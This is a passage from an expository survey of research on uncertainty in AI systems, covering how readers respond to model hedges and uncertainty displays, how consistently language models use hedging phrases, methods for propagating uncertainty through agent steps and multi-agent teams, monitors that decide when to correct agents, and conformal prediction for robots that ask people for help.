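Some researchers blame presentation when people ignore uncertainty, and they have good evidence that wording matters. Readers were less confident in more heavily hedged answers in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, and first-person hedges raised participants' accuracy in those by Kim and colleagues. Presenting uncertainty can also backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They showed the model's uncertainty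 as one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words.

| Display | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly | Clicked a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% | 55.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | not significantly different |
| Each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 31.8% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | not significantly different |

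None of the uncertainty displays made people significantly more accurate. Shading the words made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Scoring each step made them check less, perhaps because the diagram of the argument made it look as if someone had already checked it.

However, the three displays also used different measurements. The confidence shown for the whole answer and for each step came from the model's written output, while the shading came from the probability of each word. A model can assign a high probability to the next word in a false sentence, so light shading may have reassured readers about false statements. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the display from the effect of the quality of the numbers behind it.

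Most of the evidence that overreliance persists has the same problem. Kim and colleagues assigned hedges at random, some of the blood-cell errors came with reassuring scores, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that models' uncertainty estimates are often overconfident. Readers who followed these signals faithfully would still have made many mistakes. The matched hedges in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments were informative, but readers could do little with them.

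The failure to evacuate before Hurricane Charley is harder to blame on bad information, because the forecast was reasonable and many residents could have left. The evidence about why they stayed is indirect. The presentation may still have been at fault, since the map drew a precise line down the middle of the forecast cone without giving the probability that the storm would stay inside it.

A general warning can't replace a hedge on a particular answer, because it applies equally to every answer and so can't help a reader choose which ones to check. In a pre-registered experiment with 500 people, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that information about the risks of language models lowered trust in them but did not make people more confident about when to rely on them.

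### Whether a model's "perhaps" means anything

Whether readers should follow a model's hedges depends on how well the model uses them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research in which models hedged little and stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), researchers removed the correct option from medical questions and added an option to abstain. The models remained highly confident and often failed to abstain.

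A model could still use hedges consistently in its own way. If "perhaps" always went with 40% confidence and "I think" with 70%, regular users could learn what each hedge meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions.

Researchers collected every sentence in which a model used a phrase such as "I think". For each one, they had the model answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If 3 out of 10 did, the model's confidence in the sentence was 70%. They then averaged the confidence over all the sentences with "I think" to get the confidence that went with that phrase.

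These averages were off by 8 to 16 percentage points on new questions from the same set, depending on the model, and by 12 to 29 points on a different set. A user who learned what "probably" meant in answers about history could therefore misread it in answers about medicine.

Most phrases also corresponded to similar levels of confidence. This may be partly because the models gave consistent answers to most questions, which would push every phrase towards the top of the scale. Liu and Cohan reply that confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within a task, but that range doesn't show how many answers had confidence near 0.

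The order of the phrases seemed more stable at first. The table gives the correlation between a model's rankings of the same phrases on different sets of questions, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Liu and Cohan first counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase, then repeated the calculation without it.

| Model | With "no hedge" included | Hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
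| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

For most of these models, much of the stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Readers can learn something from the presence of a hedge, but little from whether it is "perhaps" or "probably". People in Zhou and colleagues' study reacted very differently to similar phrases, and the models' choice of phrase seldom justifies such different reactions. Newer models were not clearly better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, had a correlation of only 0.32 even with "no hedge" included, and its phrases were among the most tightly bunched.

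These figures measure whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct, so they don't detect mistakes that the model repeats every time. Liu and Cohan did find that correct answers tended to come with more confident phrasing, so the hedges gave some indication of whether an answer was correct.

The probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues read from the models were a much better guide to whether an answer was correct than the explanations the models wrote by default. A product could therefore use the measured probability to choose the hedge, instead of leaving the wording to the model. In their experiments, they did this by prompting the model twice, first for the answer and its probability, then for an explanation with the right degree of doubt. This approach also requires access to the probabilities and a check that they are still calibrated for the questions users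 ask.

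## Methods that carry uncertainty through an agent's steps

A model's confidence in an agent's final step can be high even if an earlier step was a guess. For example, a travel-booking agent that chose the wrong San Jose can still confidently look up that city's airport code. Researchers have therefore developed scores that account for uncertainty in earlier steps.

An uncertainty score carried through an agent's steps can show which runs have probably failed, so that someone can check them. It can also trigger a correction during the run, so that more runs succeed. Most published tests measure only how well a score predicts failure. The best evidence so far suggests that a score can predict failure fairly well and still be a poor guide to when a correction will help.

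### One score for the whole run

SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation) combines the uncertainty of every step into a single number. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent*, designed it for agents that repeatedly think, act and read the result, for example by searching Wikipedia. For a run of N steps, the formula is

U = √[(1/N) × Σ (WᵢUᵢ)²]

Uᵢ is the uncertainty of step i, computed from the probabilities of the words the model wrote, and Wᵢ is the weight of that step. If three steps have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and each has a weight of 1, the score for the run is 0.37, even though the last step alone looks safe. Increasing the middle step's weight to 2 raises the score to 0.70.

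SAUP weights each step's uncertainty by how far the run has drifted from the question and how badly the agent's thinking fits what it has just read. A small language model estimates both. The simpler version of SAUP adds the two estimates. A learned version uses them to classify the run as on course, moderately off course or far off course, but people have to label example runs to train it.

Zhao and colleagues tested how well the score separates failed runs from successful ones. They used AUROC, the same ranking measure as in the test of hidden states, on which guessing gives 0.5. The table averages the results for Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o. The first column of results uses the best method for single answers for each model.

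| Questions | Best method for single answers | All steps, equal weights | Weights from distances | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| HotpotQA (several sources) | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Including the earlier steps with equal weights improved the score by at most 0.03. The large gain on StrategyQA came from the distances, and the labelled examples added little. Zhao and colleagues did not test the distances alone, so drift from the question might predict failure almost as well without any measure of uncertainty.

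The formula also averages the steps, so ten doubtful steps score no higher than one, although each extra step is another chance to fail. SAUP's score can rank runs but is not a probability of failure. Zhao and colleagues computed it for finished runs and did not test whether an agent could use it to perform better.

### Doubt inherited from earlier decisions

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty of a decision into a part that arises at the current step and a part that comes from earlier ones. For the decision yₜ at step t of a given task, the decomposition is

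H(yₜ) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + Σ I(yₜ; yᵢ | yᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

H is entropy, and the sum runs over all earlier steps i. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing an earlier decision reduces uncertainty about the current one.

Suppose the travel agent is equally likely to read "San Jose" as the city in Costa Rica or the one in California. For Costa Rica, it always chooses the airport code SJO. For California, it is equally likely to choose San Jose's own airport or San Francisco's. Before the run starts, SJO has a probability of 50% and the other two airports have 25% each, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Once the agent has chosen a city, the remaining uncertainty is 0 bits for Costa Rica and 1 bit for California, or 0.5 bits on average. The other 1 bit comes from the choice of city. A monitor that measured only the last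 step would report no uncertainty in the runs where the agent chose Costa Rica.

UProp samples ten complete runs by default, with ten alternative decisions at each step, because an exact calculation would require exploring every possible run. It estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the earlier alternatives differ in wording from the decision the agent took.

This shortcut ignores whether the difference between decisions affected the next step. If both readings of "San Jose" led to the same airport, the true inherited uncertainty would be zero, but UProp's estimate would be as high as before. Duan and colleagues justify the estimate by assuming that similar decisions lead to similar next steps. That is plausible, but the estimate also depends on different decisions leading to different next steps. This doesn't always happen, since two differently worded searches often find the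 same page.

The test covered five models, including GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek-V3. On Linux tasks, such as finding a file, UProp had an average ranking score of 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the best of seven simpler methods, each averaged over the steps. On StrategyQA, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. Leaving out the inherited part lowered the score on the Linux tasks by 0.04 to 0.07, depending on the model, so that part does carry information despite the shortcut.

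Duan and colleagues also ran one test of task outcomes, in which two of the models attempted each Linux task ten times and the researchers kept the run with the lowest uncertainty. This raised the success rate, and selecting by UProp worked better than selecting by the other scores. The method requires ten runs per task, and the comparison did not include a simpler way of using them, such as taking the most common answer.

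### Teams of agents

SAUP and UProp were designed for one agent working through a single sequence of steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, extend the idea to teams in which an agent may receive messages from several others. The uncertainty r of an agent's output is

r = 1 − (1 − u) × (1 − a₁r₁) × (1 − a₂r₂) × …

Here u is the agent's own uncertainty, r₁ is the uncertainty of the first message it received, and a₁ is its self-reported reliance on that message, from 0 to 1. The formula assumes that the output is right only if the agent makes no mistake of its own and adopts none from the messages.

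In one example, four painters work on a mansion for 3/8 of a day, every day for three weeks, and the question is how many hours each painter worked. The right answer is 189. Two agents mistakenly divided this by four and got 47.25, and a fourth agent, the summarizer, adopted their answer.

| Message from | Answer | Uncertainty | Summarizer's reliance | Factor in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
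| Maths agent | 47.25 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Science agent | 47.25 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Code agent | 189 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.985 |

The summarizer's own uncertainty was only 0.10. Including the messages raises it to 1 − 0.9 × 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.985 = 0.469, which is a much better warning.

However, the formula raises the uncertainty with every message the agent relies on, even if the message confirms the others. Suppose ten agents send it the same answer, each with an uncertainty of 0.2 and a reliance of 0.9. The formula gives 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or 86%, before adding the receiving agent's own uncertainty. If the ten worked independently, their agreement should make the answer almost certain. Even if they always made the same mistakes, the uncertainty would be only about 20%. The ranking score doesn't reveal this problem, because it compares runs by teams of the same size.

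Liu and colleagues tested teams of four agents built on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, using questions from mathematics, medicine and programming. They compared each agent's own uncertainty with the combined score. For final answers, using the combined score improved the ranking score by a median of about 7%. Results ranged from a rise (0.600 to 0.791) for a chain of Qwen3-8B agents on medical questions to a fall (0.535 to 0.498) for a Gemma team on mathematics.

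The agents' reports of how much they relied on a message helped predict whether they would repeat its errors. When a message was wrong, agents that reported very little reliance on it repeated the error 5% of the time, compared with 97% for agents that reported the highest level of reliance. However, treating every message as fully accepted lowered the ranking score by only 0.003 to 0.044 in the tests with Qwen3-8B. Liu and colleagues suggest using the scores to replan or stop a run early, but they tested only how well the scores predict errors.

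### Keeping the other answers

A score of 0.469 warns the next agent that the answer may be wrong, but gives no hint of what the right answer might be. The group that described confidence laundering has since built a method that passes on the alternatives too. In the method of Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, an agent hands over a list of candidate answers. Each comes with a probability and a summary of the model's hidden states for that answer, usually 64 numbers long. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the probabilities:

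new pᵢ ∝ [(1 − α) × old pᵢ + α × qᵢ] × exp(ρᵢ)

The old pᵢ is the inherited probability of answer i, and qᵢ is its probability based on the new evidence alone. The network sets α, which controls how much the new evidence counts, and ρᵢ, a further correction for each answer. The symbol ∝ means the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Shi and colleagues show one recorded case, a multiple-choice statistics question whose right answer was B. They picked it afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

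| Stage | Probability of B | Probability of D | Uncertainty of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's draft | 5% | 92% | 8% |
| After a second agent's derivation | 77% | 22% | 23% |
| After a check of that derivation | 87% | 11% | 13% |

Shi and colleagues compared LProp with SAUP, UProp and two other methods on four sets of questions. Unlike most of the tests above, this one measured whether the final answers improved. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with partial credit on HotpotQA.

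| Questions | Qwen3-8B: best other method | Qwen3-8B: LProp | Mistral 7B: best other method | Mistral 7B: LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 78.7 | 83.1 | 71.9 | 80.1 |
| StrategyQA | 67.5 | 72.5 | 59.2 | 65.0 |
| MMLU mathematics | 89.2 | 89.5 | 46.8 | 58.9 |
| HotpotQA | 51.3 | 52.5 | 29.0 | 40.2 |

The comparison favours LProp, whose network was trained on 512 to 4,096 questions with known answers. SAUP and UProp can't revise an answer, so Shi and colleagues showed the agent the uncertainty score and let it reflect once. With Qwen3-8B, LProp's lead on MMLU mathematics is a single question out of 314.

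A second experiment, also with Qwen3-8B, is more informative because it varied what the second agent received while keeping the questions and evidence the same.

| What the second agent received | BoolQ | StrategyQA | MMLU mathematics | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (First agent's accuracy) | 70.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 47.9% |
| Probabilities only | 78.1% | 66.7% | 89.8% | 47.3% |
| A short text summary of the first agent's evidence | 82.5% | 73.3% | 90.8% | 49.6% |
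| Probabilities and hidden states | 84.0% | 75.2% | 91.4% | 51.4% |

Probabilities alone helped on BoolQ but hardly at all elsewhere. A text summary of at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) came within two points of the full method on every dataset. Some of that gap may be chance, and the summary has the advantage of working with any language model. The result fits the earlier finding that orchestrators' performance dropped most when they lost their subagents' evidence.

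LProp can recover only answers already on its list of candidates. For HotpotQA, the list came from four attempts by the first agent, and LProp corrected only 21 of that agent's 267 wrong answers. The evidence also arrived on a fixed schedule, so the agent never had to decide whether it was uncertain enough to search again.

### The same methods in other tests

Each of these methods did best in its own developers' experiments, but SAUP and UProp did much worse in later ones. On StrategyQA with Qwen3-8B, Shi and colleagues measured ranking scores of 0.51 for SAUP and 0.46 for UProp, which are no better than guessing. On medical questions, Liu and colleagues measured 0.65 for UProp in a chain of Qwen3-8B agents. The probability that the last agent assigned to its own text, without any information about earlier steps, scored 0.75, and PropUQ-MAS raised this to 0.84.

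These tests used different models and set-ups, so they don't refute the original results. The reflection step that Shi and colleagues added may also have hurt SAUP and UProp, because the scores described the run before the agent reflected, but the test compared them with the answer it gave afterwards. Still, the size of the drop suggests that a published ranking score may not carry over to another agent.

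A common protocol would make such comparisons fairer. Lin and colleagues propose one that checks calibration at several points during a run, and tested it on four models in three experiments with up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. An estimator that can't beat this baseline probably adds little, since long runs are often a sign of trouble anyway.

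They also found that combining all the points in a run can hide overconfidence near the end. Suppose an agent is 60% confident early on, when 80% of runs will succeed, and 80% confident later, when only 60% of the remaining runs will. With equal numbers of early and late points, the average confidence and the average success rate are both 70%, so the agent looks well calibrated even though it is overconfident just before it delivers its answer.

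### When a correct alarm does not help

An alarm is useful only if the system can do something about the problem. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured this directly by correcting an agent at every step.

The researchers started with 1,864 runs by two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B. The tasks were writing code for simulated apps (AppWorld), doing household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld) and shopping in a simulated store (WebShop). For every step of a run except the last, they replayed the run up to that step, gave the agent a correction, and let it finish. They tried four kinds of correction: reflection by the agent itself, feedback from a critic, a next action chosen by a stronger model, and advice drawn from past failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

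On AppWorld, 14 uncertainty measures together predicted failure with a ranking score of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. But corrections also spoiled runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Correcting at a randomly chosen step caused an average loss in these runs of up to 14 percentage points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen, depending on the kind of correction.

This harm can cancel the benefit of a good alarm. Suppose 70 of 100 runs would succeed without correction, and correction fixes one in five failing runs but breaks one in seven successful ones.

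| Which runs the system corrects | Rescued | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| 20 failing and 20 successful runs | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Only the 30 failing runs | 6 | 0 | +6 |

The alarm in the middle row detects two thirds of the failures but adds only about one successful run per 100. Even a perfect alarm adds only six, because most failing runs can't be rescued this way.

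The system must also correct the agent at the right moment. In Li and colleagues' data, the measures that best predicted failure were not the best at finding the step where a correction would help. Ranking the measures by each ability gave two rankings with a correlation of −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen. P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own step being correct, was the best at finding the right step, although it was one of the weakest predictors of failure for Gemma. It was still a poor guide, because its ranking of the steps in a failed run had a median correlation of only 0.15 with how much the advice from past failures would help at each step.

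Finding the agent's mistake does not solve this problem either. In runs that could be rescued, the first step a judge considered wrong was typically in the last third of the run, while corrections helped most in the middle. The agent may already have committed to a bad plan by the time an error is visible, though the experiment doesn't establish this as the reason.

Li and colleagues then trained a monitor, VoS (Value of Steering), to predict how much a correction would change the result. They also limited how many successful runs it could disturb. To see whether the training target mattered, they trained the same monitor to predict other things. Gemma completed 69.0% of the AppWorld tasks without correction. In the table, "after the run" means the monitor was given the whole run and could go back to an earlier step.

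| What the monitor learned to predict | Tasks completed, correcting after the run | Tasks completed, correcting during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the run fails | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Whether a correction helps, yes or no | 70.8% | 72.1% |
| Whether the step is wrong | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| Chance of success without a correction | 71.4% | 72.1% |
| How much a correction changes the result | 73.4% | 73.6% |

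The first column supports the main argument well. A monitor trained to predict failure gained almost nothing, while one trained on the effect of corrections gained more than four points. The second column is weaker evidence, because predicting failure achieved most of the gain there and the differences between the targets are smaller than the variation between repeated splits of the data (about 1.8 points for VoS).

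VoS raised scores by an average of 7.8 points across the three benchmarks, both agents and both correction methods. It beat the best of five existing triggers in 11 of 12 settings. Running the agent again can itself improve scores, but VoS was still the best in 10 settings after the researchers subtracted that effect.

A trigger for choosing which runs to correct is important only when the agent usually succeeds, because an agent that usually fails has little to lose from a correction. Qwen completed only 52.5% of the ALFWorld tasks by itself. Correcting every run once, partway through, raised this to 69.0%, close to the 71.1% with VoS. On AppWorld, where Qwen completed 65.5% of tasks by itself, correcting every run lowered its score by 9.9 points.

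*Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents* uses a simplified version of SAUP to decide when GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 should retry a step. The retries lowered the average uncertainty of a run by 6–20% and improved task success. Only the improvement in task success shows that the method works, because retrying uncertain steps tends to lower the uncertainty score even if the code gets no better.

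### Acting on stated confidence when errors are costly

The simplest way to use uncertainty is to withhold an answer that is too likely to be wrong. As with braking, the threshold depends on the consequences. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above c/(1 + c), or 75% when c is 3.

Shi and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of when withholding uncertain answers would help. On BoolQ with Qwen3-8B, LProp was right on 83.1% of all questions and on 91.9% after it discarded the 30% of answers with the highest uncertainty, so about 63% of the discarded answers were right. Withholding all of them would improve the overall result only if a wrong answer did more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a right one did good. Studies of uncertainty often report the rise in accuracy among the remaining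 answers, but accuracy can rise even when many of the discarded answers were right.

A model could also apply the rule itself, using the confidence it states. This would fail for Gemma in Li and colleagues' study. Gemma stated 100% confidence at 86% of its steps, so it would go ahead at all of those steps, whatever the penalty for an error.

AUQ (Agentic UQ), one of the five existing triggers, makes the agent reflect whenever its stated confidence is low. When Li and colleagues used it to correct finished runs, Qwen's success on ALFWorld rose from 52.5% to 62.4%, but both models did slightly worse on AppWorld. Li and colleagues reproduced only AUQ's trigger, so the full method may do better. None of these studies raised the penalty for wrong answers to see whether the agents became more cautious, which would be the most direct test of whether they act on their own confidence.

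### Access, cost and what a score leaves out

LProp needs a model's hidden states, and its trained parts generally have to be refitted for a different model. VoS needs the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Developers who use a commercial model through its interface often can't get either. Stated confidence is available from any model, but a monitor that used it alone achieved at most about a third of VoS's gain on AppWorld.

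The methods also differ widely in how much compute they need. On BoolQ with Qwen3-8B, LProp processed an average of 578 tokens per question, compared with 4,489 for UProp, which has to sample many runs, and 4,733 for AUQ. These figures leave out LProp's training. VoS takes little compute to run, but to build its training data, a developer has to rerun the agent from every step with every kind of correction, and repeat this for each new agent and type of task.

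A single score also doesn't show why an agent is uncertain. The agent may lack a fact, in which case a search would help, or its calculation may contain a mistake, in which case a check would help. The request may also be ambiguous. When Li and colleagues let their monitor choose between the four kinds of correction, it did no better than when it always used the advice from past failures.

None of those four corrections involved asking the user. If a customer asks for a flight to "San Jose" and gives no other clue, neither reflection nor a stronger model can determine which city the customer means. The agent has to recognise that only the customer knows the missing information, and it can't infer that from a high uncertainty score alone.

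## A robot that asks for help when several actions remain plausible

An agent that can ask its user for help needs a rule for when it is unsure enough to ask. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) proposed one for robots that plan with a language model. They believe they were the first to use conformal prediction, a method for building prediction sets, in this kind of planning. Several later planners build on their work.

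In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and its probabilities for the letters A to E serve as confidence scores. The robot keeps every option whose score reaches a cut-off. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks one or stops the robot.

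### Setting the cut-off with 99 examples

A fixed cut-off of, say, 20% would be safe only if the model's probabilities were reliable. Conformal prediction instead derives the cut-off from cases with known answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets out the procedure. Suppose the robot's maker has labelled the right action for each of 99 requests and wants the robot's list to miss the right action at most 10% of the time.

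1. The maker gives each example a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right action. If the model gave the right action 70%, the score is 0.3. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
2. The maker sorts the scores and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90. Suppose this 90th smallest score is 0.85.
3. For a new request, the robot keeps every action that scores 0.85 or less, which means every action with a probability of at least 15%.

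If the model gives the plastic bowl 62% and the metal one 30%, the robot keeps both options and asks for help. It goes ahead with the plastic bowl if the model gives that option 93%.

If the new request comes from the same source as the 99 examples, the score of its right action is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the list contains the right action 90% of the time. In general, for n examples and an error limit α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

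This argument assumes nothing about the model, so it holds even if the model's probabilities are meaningless. A bad model just produces longer lists. The method is therefore attractive for overconfident language models.

The 90% is an average, and with only 99 examples, the actual figure for a particular cut-off typically differs from it by about 3 points. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and adjusted the cut-off so that the target would hold with 99% confidence.

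The average also covers both easy and hard requests. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that this version of the method tends to miss the right answer too often in hard groups of cases. The guarantee also doesn't cover how often the robot is right when it acts alone. Suppose it asks for help with 60 of 100 requests, and the right action is on the list for all 60. All ten permitted errors could then fall among the other 40, and the robot would be wrong in a quarter of the cases it handled by itself.

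The rule also depends only on how many options remain, regardless of how harmful a mistake would be. With the 15% cut-off, the robot would microwave a bowl without asking if it were 88% sure it had the right one, even if a mistake could start a fire. The maker has to set the error limit based on the worst possible mistake, or use an extension called risk control, which can treat some mistakes as worse than others.

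### A guarantee for the whole task

If the 10% error limit applied to each choice separately, errors would accumulate over a longer task, as in the three-stage pipeline. Each choice also affects the next situation, so the steps are not independent draws from the same distribution.

Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one example and score it by its weakest step. If the model gave the right actions probabilities of 90%, 30% and 80%, the task's score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The maker ranks the tasks' scores to find the cut-off, which the robot applies at every step. If the right action at the weakest step makes the list, the right actions at all the other steps do too, so the 90% target now applies to the whole task. But the cut-off has to suit the hardest step, so the robot may ask unnecessary questions at the easy ones.

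### How often the robots asked

The researchers first tested the method in simulation, with vague instructions such as "a few blocks". Across three kinds of ambiguity, it came closer overall to the 85% target than the other methods, which included asking the model directly whether it was certain.

They then compared it on real robots with a simpler rule, which adds options, most probable first, until their total probability reaches a set level. They chose that level so that both rules would produce equally good plans, so the main difference was how many questions the robot asked.

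| Task and rule | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Sorting food, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food, conformal prediction | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, conformal prediction | 87% | 76% | 67% |

Asking clearly helped, but the robots asked often. In the kitchen, asking in 67 of 100 trials raised the number of right plans from 62 to 87. About 25 of the 67 questions therefore turned a wrong plan into a right one. At that rate, asking is worthwhile only if a wrong plan does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a question. Putting a metal bowl in the microwave easily meets that condition, but putting a bottle in the wrong bin may not.

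The kitchen robot met its 85% target for correct plans but completed only 76% of tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot identifies objects correctly and can carry out the action it chooses. It also assumes that new requests resemble the calibration examples. Ren and colleagues drew both the requests and the examples from distributions they had defined themselves, so the experiments don't show how well the guarantee would hold in a real home.

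When the researchers replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases, up from 67%. The upstream model's unreliable confidence thus made the robot ask more often without increasing its errors.

### Fewer and better questions

Later work tries to make robots ask for help less often. *Introspective Planning*, for example, uses a library of worked examples to bring a model's uncertainty closer to the real ambiguity of the task. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on errands in a grid world, such as putting a ball next to a key. Before training, the model kept all six possible actions as options at every step, so the robot always asked for help and could do nothing by itself. Its coverage, the share of errands planned correctly with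 help, was still 100%.

After ordinary training, the model asked for help at 12.7% of steps. When the researchers also penalized it for listing more than one action, that rate fell to 9.7%, and the share of errands completed without a question rose from 41% to 50%. Both versions planned 98.7% of errands correctly, well above the 95% target, so they were more cautious than necessary. With an 85% target, the penalized model asked for help at 1% of steps and planned 97% of errands correctly.

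Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, addressed the assumption that the robot can do whatever the planner chooses. Their robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and uses a second model to judge which results fit the instruction. If only one result remains in the prediction set, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls and show it what to do.

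Suppose the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side", and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. A model that evaluates only these options may pick one confidently. Yuan and colleagues first have the model list what the user might mean, so it accounts for the possibility that the user is left-handed and none of the movements is suitable.

The calibrated robot succeeded on ambiguous instructions 15 percentage points more often than a robot that used the same kind of judge without calibration, a difference of only three trials in 20. In a task with a cup, people had to intervene during 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in as needed. But the researchers counted each question as a single step of intervention, which may understate how disruptive it is. The choice of scores also mattered, since some versions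 of the robot asked for help almost every time when the judge reasoned step by step before giving its confidence.

*From Debate to Decision* (2026) applies prediction sets to groups of language models that debate a question. The system answers if only one option remains in the set and otherwise passes the options to a person. When the models agreed on a wrong answer, the set still contained more than one option in 81.9% of cases, so the system could have caught those errors. A plain confidence threshold can catch as many, but it doesn't give the person a list of alternatives.

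### When new cases differ from the examples

That safeguard weakens if the agents influence one another in ways the calibration examples didn't include. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), prediction sets built for 90% coverage contained the right answer 74% of the time when the other agents unanimously backed a wrong one. On questions where the model had low confidence, coverage fell from 87% to 47%. A check for unusual questions would not detect this drop, because the questions stay the same and only the model's confidence in the answers changes.

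A change in conditions can also make a cut-off too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026), which predicts the cost and carbon emissions of AI agents, set its bounds using short conversations and applied them to long ones. The bounds held 98.8% of the time instead of the intended 90%. Updating the cut-off as results came in restored the 90%. Such updating works only if the system soon learns whether its predictions were right, and it controls the average risk over time, not the risk at a particular moment. In Wang and colleagues' study, coverage stayed above the 95% target when the robot moved to a new grid with cones, hydrants and cars, though that grid was also smaller.

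In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) propose widening a planner's safety margins in advance. They simulated a vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, then gradually changed where the obstacles were heading. A planner with margins from the original conditions often failed to stay safe if it planned only once, at the start. Replanning at every step prevented many of the collisions, even when the margins no longer had the promised coverage.

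Their own planner measures the obstacles' sideways speed, generates artificial calibration examples for those conditions, and adds a margin for the difference between these examples and reality. It met the 90% target in all ten test environments. The generator had trained on five of them, and most of the others lay between those five, so this was a fairly mild test of unfamiliar conditions. The method increased computing time from 42 milliseconds per step to as much as half a second, in which a car at 45 mph travels 10 m.

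If a robot keeps wider margins around people or other robots, they may respond by moving in ways that the old examples don't describe. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that updating the margins can therefore invalidate the guarantee, and adds an allowance for the change.

### Looking again, slowing down and stopping

Asking for help is one of several cautious responses. Suppose the kitchen robot is 70% sure that a bowl is plastic. Microwaving a metal bowl does 100 units of harm, leaving the food cold does 10, and asking a question does 2. Taking a closer look does 0.5 and reduces the chance of a mistake to 2%.

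| Response | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Microwave the bowl now | 30 |
| Leave it on the counter | 10 |
| Look more closely, then decide | 2.5 |
| Ask | 2 |

Asking is slightly better here, but if the owner is asleep and the penalty for asking is 5, the robot should look more closely instead. Another look won't help if the robot is unsure which bowl the owner wants.

A reversible action is useful when nobody can answer in time. In the travel example, a fully refundable ticket that cost $40 extra would be worse than a $5 question but much better than a guess with an expected cost of $147. For a vehicle, slowing down gives the sensors time to collect more data and shortens the stopping distance. Slowing down helps less if the system then ignores the new data, as Uber's software did when it discarded an object's history.

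Whether stopping is the safest response depends on where the vehicle stops and how many others stop with it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled the traffic lights in about a third of the city. Waymo driverless cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025), and some blocked intersections.

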